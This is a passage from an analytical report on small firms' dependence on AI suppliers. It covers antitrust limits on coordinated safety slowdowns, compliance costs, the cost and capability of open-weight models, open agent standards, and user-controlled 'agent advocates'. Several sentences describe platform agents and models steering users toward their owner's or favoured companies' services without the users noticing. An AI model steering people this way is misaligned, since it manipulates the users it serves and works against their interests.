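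Starting with existing law makes sense when a harmed company knows what happened to it. Windsurf, for example, could have complained the day it lost access to Claude. This approach works less well for a shop that an agent leaves out without telling it, because the shop can't identify what to complain about until someone makes the agent's owner explain its rankings.

### Permission to slow down together

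Competition law can also hinder safety, because it restricts what rivals may agree to do together. In June 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in AI development, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. The companies had a reason to want an agreement, since no lab felt able to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The July article also reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework.

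On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei wrote that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company wouldn't wait for one.

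Less than a week later, four paying subscribers sued the companies, arguing that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept companies asking the government for regulation.

According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, some senators had already tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill. The Trump administration was hostile to the companies' broader request. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", though Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*,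 notes that this was his personal opinion. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also dismissed it as a ruse.

A slowdown protects the leading companies only if it also binds their challengers. Suppose the leaders are 12 months ahead and work at half speed for a year. A challenger that stays at full speed cuts the gap to six months. If regulation slows the challenger equally, the gap stays at 12 months. Ferguson's suspicion of a slowdown combined with regulation of challengers is therefore reasonable. But a sincere company would ask for the same combination, because if the danger is real, a slowdown that exempts challengers may only delay it. We therefore can't judge whether the policy is good from the companies'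 motives.

Most antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome official guidance. The Justice Department can give such guidance in a business review letter, where it tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they describe. One contributor doubted that officials are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves AI companies more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

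The risk to businesses that rely on these companies depends on what the companies discuss. They can share safety test results without sharing prices or plans to cut off customers. An agreement to delay new models is closer to ordinary collusion, because it relieves each company of the pressure to compete with a rival's better product. If officials allow such an agreement, they could limit it to training and release dates, attend the meetings and set an expiry date. A small agent maker would still wait longer for better models, but its suppliers would have less chance to agree on what to charge it.

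### Who can afford the rules

Safety rules can entrench large companies even without an exemption. When Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. They would have a point about costs, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If certifying an agent cost $500,000 a year, a company with a million users would pay 50 cents per user, and one with 10,000 users would pay $50 per user.

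A size threshold spares smaller companies the expense of complying. The Digital Markets Act and the ACCESS Act both confine their duties to large platforms. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill against self-preferencing, would do the same, and the FTC and the Justice Department would jointly decide which services it covers. Ramzanali and Rajan rejected size thresholds in favour of a rule for all model suppliers. Their rule would take effect without a long dispute over which companies are large enough to be covered, but it would also burden startups that have no power over others.

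Thresholds can also discourage growth. Suppose a company earns a 10% profit before compliance costs and must spend $2 million a year on compliance once its revenue passes $100 million. It earns $9.9 million on revenue of $99 million, but after crossing the threshold it won't earn that much again until its revenue reaches $119 million. Duties that increase gradually with size would avoid this sudden drop in profit.

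Company size is a better test for deciding who has duties about market power than for deciding who has safety duties. A small company that favours its own products will mostly lose customers, but a small company could still release a model that helps someone make a virus. Safety duties should therefore depend on what a model can do. They will then apply to some small developers, and governments could pay for the required tests if they don't want the cost to drive those developers out of the market.

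A threshold also doesn't protect small firms from rules that their suppliers must apply to them. If the law makes a large supplier vet the people who use its strongest model, a ten-person biotech firm has to pass the vetting even though the law exempts the firm itself. Lawmakers could require the supplier to decide within a fixed time, give reasons and let the firm appeal to someone outside the supplier.

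## Can open models, open standards and user-controlled agents reduce dependence?

A small firm can try to depend less on AI companies without waiting for a new law. It can run its agent on an open-weight model, connect the agent to other software through open standards, or use an agent it controls. Each option takes some power away from a supplier, but the firm will still depend on others.

### How far behind open models are

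*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. AI companies may have had private models that reached these scores earlier.

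How far open models lag depends on the task. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beat Claude Opus 5.5 on one public coding test, by 74.2% to 71.3%, but passed only 20.5% of very long tasks, compared with 60.1% for Opus. A shop that wants an agent to answer customers may lose little by choosing Ergo, but a software firm that leaves agents to work overnight could lose a lot.

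Open models are also cheaper. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, while Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2. The saving is smaller for some stronger open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on another index, at 60% of the price.

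Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that companies worried about their AI bills are moving to cheaper open models. Amazon earns money from hosting such models, which gives him an interest in saying this. Even a firm that never switches can benefit from open models, because its supplier has less room to raise prices if the firm has a tested alternative. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear that cheap and capable open models will turn AI models into a commodity, which would badly hurt the leading suppliers' profits but benefit most of their customers.

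### What a solved task costs

A cheap model may not save money if it fails more often. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed about 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding evaluation, while Opus 5.5 passed about 85%. Ergo cost $1.41 a task, a tenth as much as Opus.

If failures cost nothing beyond the model's fee, each solved task costs $1.41 ÷ 0.65 = $2.17 with Ergo and $14.10 ÷ 0.85 = $16.59 with Opus. Ergo is then about 7.6 times cheaper. But someone usually has to notice a failure and clean up after it. If each failure costs F dollars, the cost per solved task is:

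(price per attempt + share that fail × F) ÷ share that succeed

| Cost of a failure | Ergo, per solved task | Opus 5.5, per solved task | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.17 | $16.59 | Ergo, by 7.6 times |
| $10 | $7.55 | $18.35 | Ergo, by 2.4 times |
| $40 | $23.71 | $23.65 | About equal |
| $100 | $56.02 | $34.24 | Opus, by 1.6 times |

Ergo's advantage disappears when each failure costs about $40, or just over half an hour of work for a developer paid $75 an hour. The break-even point is the same if she spends that time checking every attempt, not just the failures. Ergo takes an average of 1.54 attempts per solved task and Opus takes 1.18, so she has more checking to do with Ergo.

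An automatic test can catch failures very cheaply, so a firm can use both models. Suppose it gives every task to Ergo first and sends only the failures to Opus, and Ergo solves nothing that Opus couldn't. The firm pays $1.41 + 0.35 × $14.10 = $6.35 per task and still solves 85% of them. That works out to $7.46 per solved task, less than half the cost of using Opus alone. The firm also spends 65% less on Opus, though it still needs Opus for the hard tasks, which may cost more than average.

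A mistake that no test catches could cost more than the $12.69 saved on the attempt. If an agent breaks the sewing-machine shop's checkout on a Friday night, for example, the owners could lose a weekend's sales.

### Who runs the model

Few small firms can run a model like Ergo themselves. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model's smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, or four of the newer GB300s. If the eight chips rented for $4 an hour each, they would cost about $23,000 a month, whether or not the firm used them. A firm paying Amazon $1.41 a task would need more than 16,000 tasks a month before running its own copy saved money, and the sewing-machine shop might have 300.

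Smaller models need less hardware, but Mozilla puts the best open model that runs on a single graphics chip 23 points below the top of its index. Such a model may still be able to answer questions about delivery dates, and no supplier could cut the shop off from it. But one of the owners would have to install it, keep it secure and fix it when it broke.

Even professional developers find it hard to put open models into working products. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely to make it into a working product. Developers complained most often about computing costs, security and maintenance, and only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has little reason to exaggerate these problems.

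Most small firms will therefore rent an open model from a hosting company. They then depend on the host, but they can move to another without rewriting their prompts. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, one of the large independent hosts, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

The model's licence affects how many hosts a firm can choose from. Anyone who follows Amazon's usage rules may build Ergo into a product, modify it and sell the result without paying a licence fee. But a company that sells access to the model itself needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue in any 12 months. Cornelißen notes that the $20 million includes revenue from all their business, not just from Ergo. Amazon can therefore decide which of these companies compete with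 it as hosts.

Ergo may also be hard to run elsewhere at first, because Amazon optimised it for its own chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). A firm that switches from Claude to Ergo to avoid depending on Anthropic may end up renting from Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

### If developers stop releasing models

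*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. This loss of control is the strongest protection open weights offer. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from everyone couldn't have switched off copies of an open-weight model already running on other companies' computers abroad.

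However, developers can stop publishing new open models. If they all stopped today and closed models kept improving, the best open model would go from 93 to 458 days behind in a year. The sewing-machine shop might not notice, since its customers would still ask about the same machines, but a company selling a coding agent would soon lose customers to rivals with better models.

Other developers could train the last open models further but would struggle to rebuild them from scratch. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

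The supply of open models also depends heavily on one country. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called this a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on China, and said that "the monetization phase has begun". DeepSeek raised its output token prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August, but any company with rising costs might have done the same. Customers could also look for another host with the same model, which they can't do when the supplier of a closed model raises its price.

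American firms face some political risk if they use Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) says a proposed disclosure rule would cover companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. As of October, the government had not put the developers of these models on its trade blacklist, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

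The House committee also complained in November that the United States had no open model that could compete on price and performance. Amazon released Ergo less than two weeks later. In Amazon's coding evaluation, Ergo passed 65.4% of tasks, compared with 58.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and cost about 10% less per task. These results weaken the committee's complaint, although Kimi leads on Raschka's index and most of the public tests that Amazon reported.

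### What open standards connect

Changing models is easier if the rest of the agent stays in place. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. The maker of the shop's stock software can write a small program, called an MCP server, that lists what the software can do, such as looking up a machine or changing a count. Any agent that supports MCP can read the list and use those functions.

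Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes a "card" describing its skills, and other agents can send it tasks and follow their progress. A shopper's agent could use Agent2Agent to ask a shop's agent whether a sewing machine can handle leather.

Suppose the shop wants to try four agents with its stock list, email and accounts. Without a standard, it might need 12 separate connections, but with MCP it needs only three servers, which all four agents can use. This makes switching easier, but it doesn't transfer what the old agent has learned about the shop's customers and rules. The shop's owners can keep those records in their own database and let each agent read them through MCP. If they leave the records in the agent's memory, they depend on the agent's provider to let them take a usable copy.

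The French competition authority wants the industry to guarantee that users can switch agents "without any significant loss of information or functionality", according to PPC Land. None of these protocols guarantees this.

### Who controls the standards

Anthropic and Google have given up formal ownership of their protocols. Google transferred Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block as a fund within the Linux Foundation.

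The commerce protocols remain closer to the companies that profit from them. OpenAI developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) with Stripe. A Tech Council steers Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), and PPC Land reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council in April 2026. This makes UCP less dependent on Google, but all five new members are large companies.

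A standard can be open to everyone and still favour its sponsors. ACP's licence lets anyone copy and change it, but a merchant has to apply to join OpenAI's programme. Sponsors can also get the features they need added first. A big retailer will want a standard to handle loyalty points and orders with many items. The sewing-machine shop needs a good way to describe the condition of a 40-year-old machine, and it can't send an engineer to meetings to ask for one.

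A standard also doesn't oblige companies to deal with each other. Amazon and Meta both sit on the council that steers UCP, yet Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent five months after they joined.

Adoption of open standards is uneven. When Anthropic donated MCP, it counted more than 10,000 active public servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol. More than 100 companies backed Agent2Agent when it moved to the Linux Foundation, though a company can back a standard without using it. Hardly any websites used UCP in May 2026. PPC Land reports that UCP and ACP don't work with each other, so a shop that wants to support both has to implement each separately.

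MCP therefore already helps firms change agents, while the commerce protocols have yet to make most shops less dependent on anyone.

### Agents that work only for their users

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish "platform agents", which serve the companies that control them, from "agent advocates", which act only for their users. Most real agents would fall between the two. An advocate could browse a marketplace for a shopper and leave out the ads, or combine a user's messages from several services so that she could leave one without losing touch with her friends.

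They expect platform agents by default for several reasons. Large platforms already have the users, as well as the data needed to improve agents. They have invested billions in AI and want a return. They can buy or undercut small competitors, while larger challengers such as OpenAI mostly hope to become platforms themselves. Users may also prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient.

Advocates would need capable models that no platform can withdraw. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a small company could build an advocate on a closed model, but call this "too fragile a foundation" because the supplier might change its strategy. They also doubt that companies like Meta and Google would let others use their open models to take revenue from their platforms, so they want governments to fund public models. A public consortium in Switzerland has shown that this is possible by training a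 model on public supercomputers and releasing the weights, data and code.

Computing power is the next obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2025 that personal devices probably wouldn't be able to run good enough models for some time, and they still can't run one of Ergo's size. Advocates would therefore need affordable computing in data centers, ideally with encryption that keeps the owners from reading users' information. They would also need laws to stop platforms from blocking them.

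People need some way to trust each other's agents. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that identify who is responsible for an agent, and independent clearinghouses that check transactions for fraud and collusion. They don't think clearinghouses would turn into new platforms, because each would do only one job. But they model clearinghouses on payment networks, where card processors also have a narrow job and already decide which kinds of goods people can sell online. If most agents refused to trade without a clearinghouse's approval, that clearinghouse would be a gatekeeper too.

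User-controlled agents may be harder to fund than to build. Suppose an agent costs $6 a month to run, and a shopper buys two things a month through it. A platform's agent that takes a $5 commission on each sale earns $10 a month, so the platform can offer it for free. A user-controlled agent that takes no commission has to charge the shopper at least $6, and she will pay only if she believes it saves her more than that. People rarely notice when a chatbot steers them, so she may never learn how much the free agent's steering costs her.

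Businesses are more promising customers for advocates because they already pay for software and can compare an agent's results with their accounts. But even a paying customer can't be sure an agent is loyal. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't solved that problem, and that a company could offer advocates at first and later turn them into platform agents.

### The test of OpenClaw

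OpenClaw already has some features of an agent advocate. It is free, people run it on their own computers, and it keeps its memory there in ordinary files. No advertiser pays to have it recommend a shop. But many of its users ran it on Claude, and their costs rose when Anthropic stopped covering that use in its subscriptions.

Those users were still better off than people who lose access to a closed agent, because they kept the software, its memory and its connections to their other tools, and could try a different model the same day. Whether switching models would save money depends on how much mistakes cost.

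The shop's ten tasks a day cost between $150 and $600 a month with Claude. An open model at a tenth of the price would save between $135 and $540. If it failed 20 percentage points more often, as Ergo did against Opus, the shop would have 60 extra failures a month, which would cost $300 at $5 each. Switching would then save money if the Claude bill was near the top of the range, but not if it was near the bottom.

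Controlling the harness also doesn't give users full control over what the agent does. A model trained to prefer certain companies' services may still prefer them inside OpenClaw, and a closed model's supplier can change it without asking. An open model can have the same biases, but the user can keep the version she has tested. Unless she runs the model herself, whoever hosts it receives the information she sends. Many people also give OpenClaw instructions through WhatsApp, a connection Meta could cut off.

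Amazon now offers its own open-source alternative, Kiro Crew. The Stack reports that it began inside Amazon as a safer version of OpenClaw for businesses, and that more than 39,000 people there had used it. A firm can get both a free harness and a downloadable model from Amazon, which hopes to sell the firm the computing power to run them.

The firm could later take both to another cloud company, especially if it had kept its records in its own files. A software company could set up and maintain the system itself, but the two-person shop would probably hire someone to do it and would then depend on that person or company instead.
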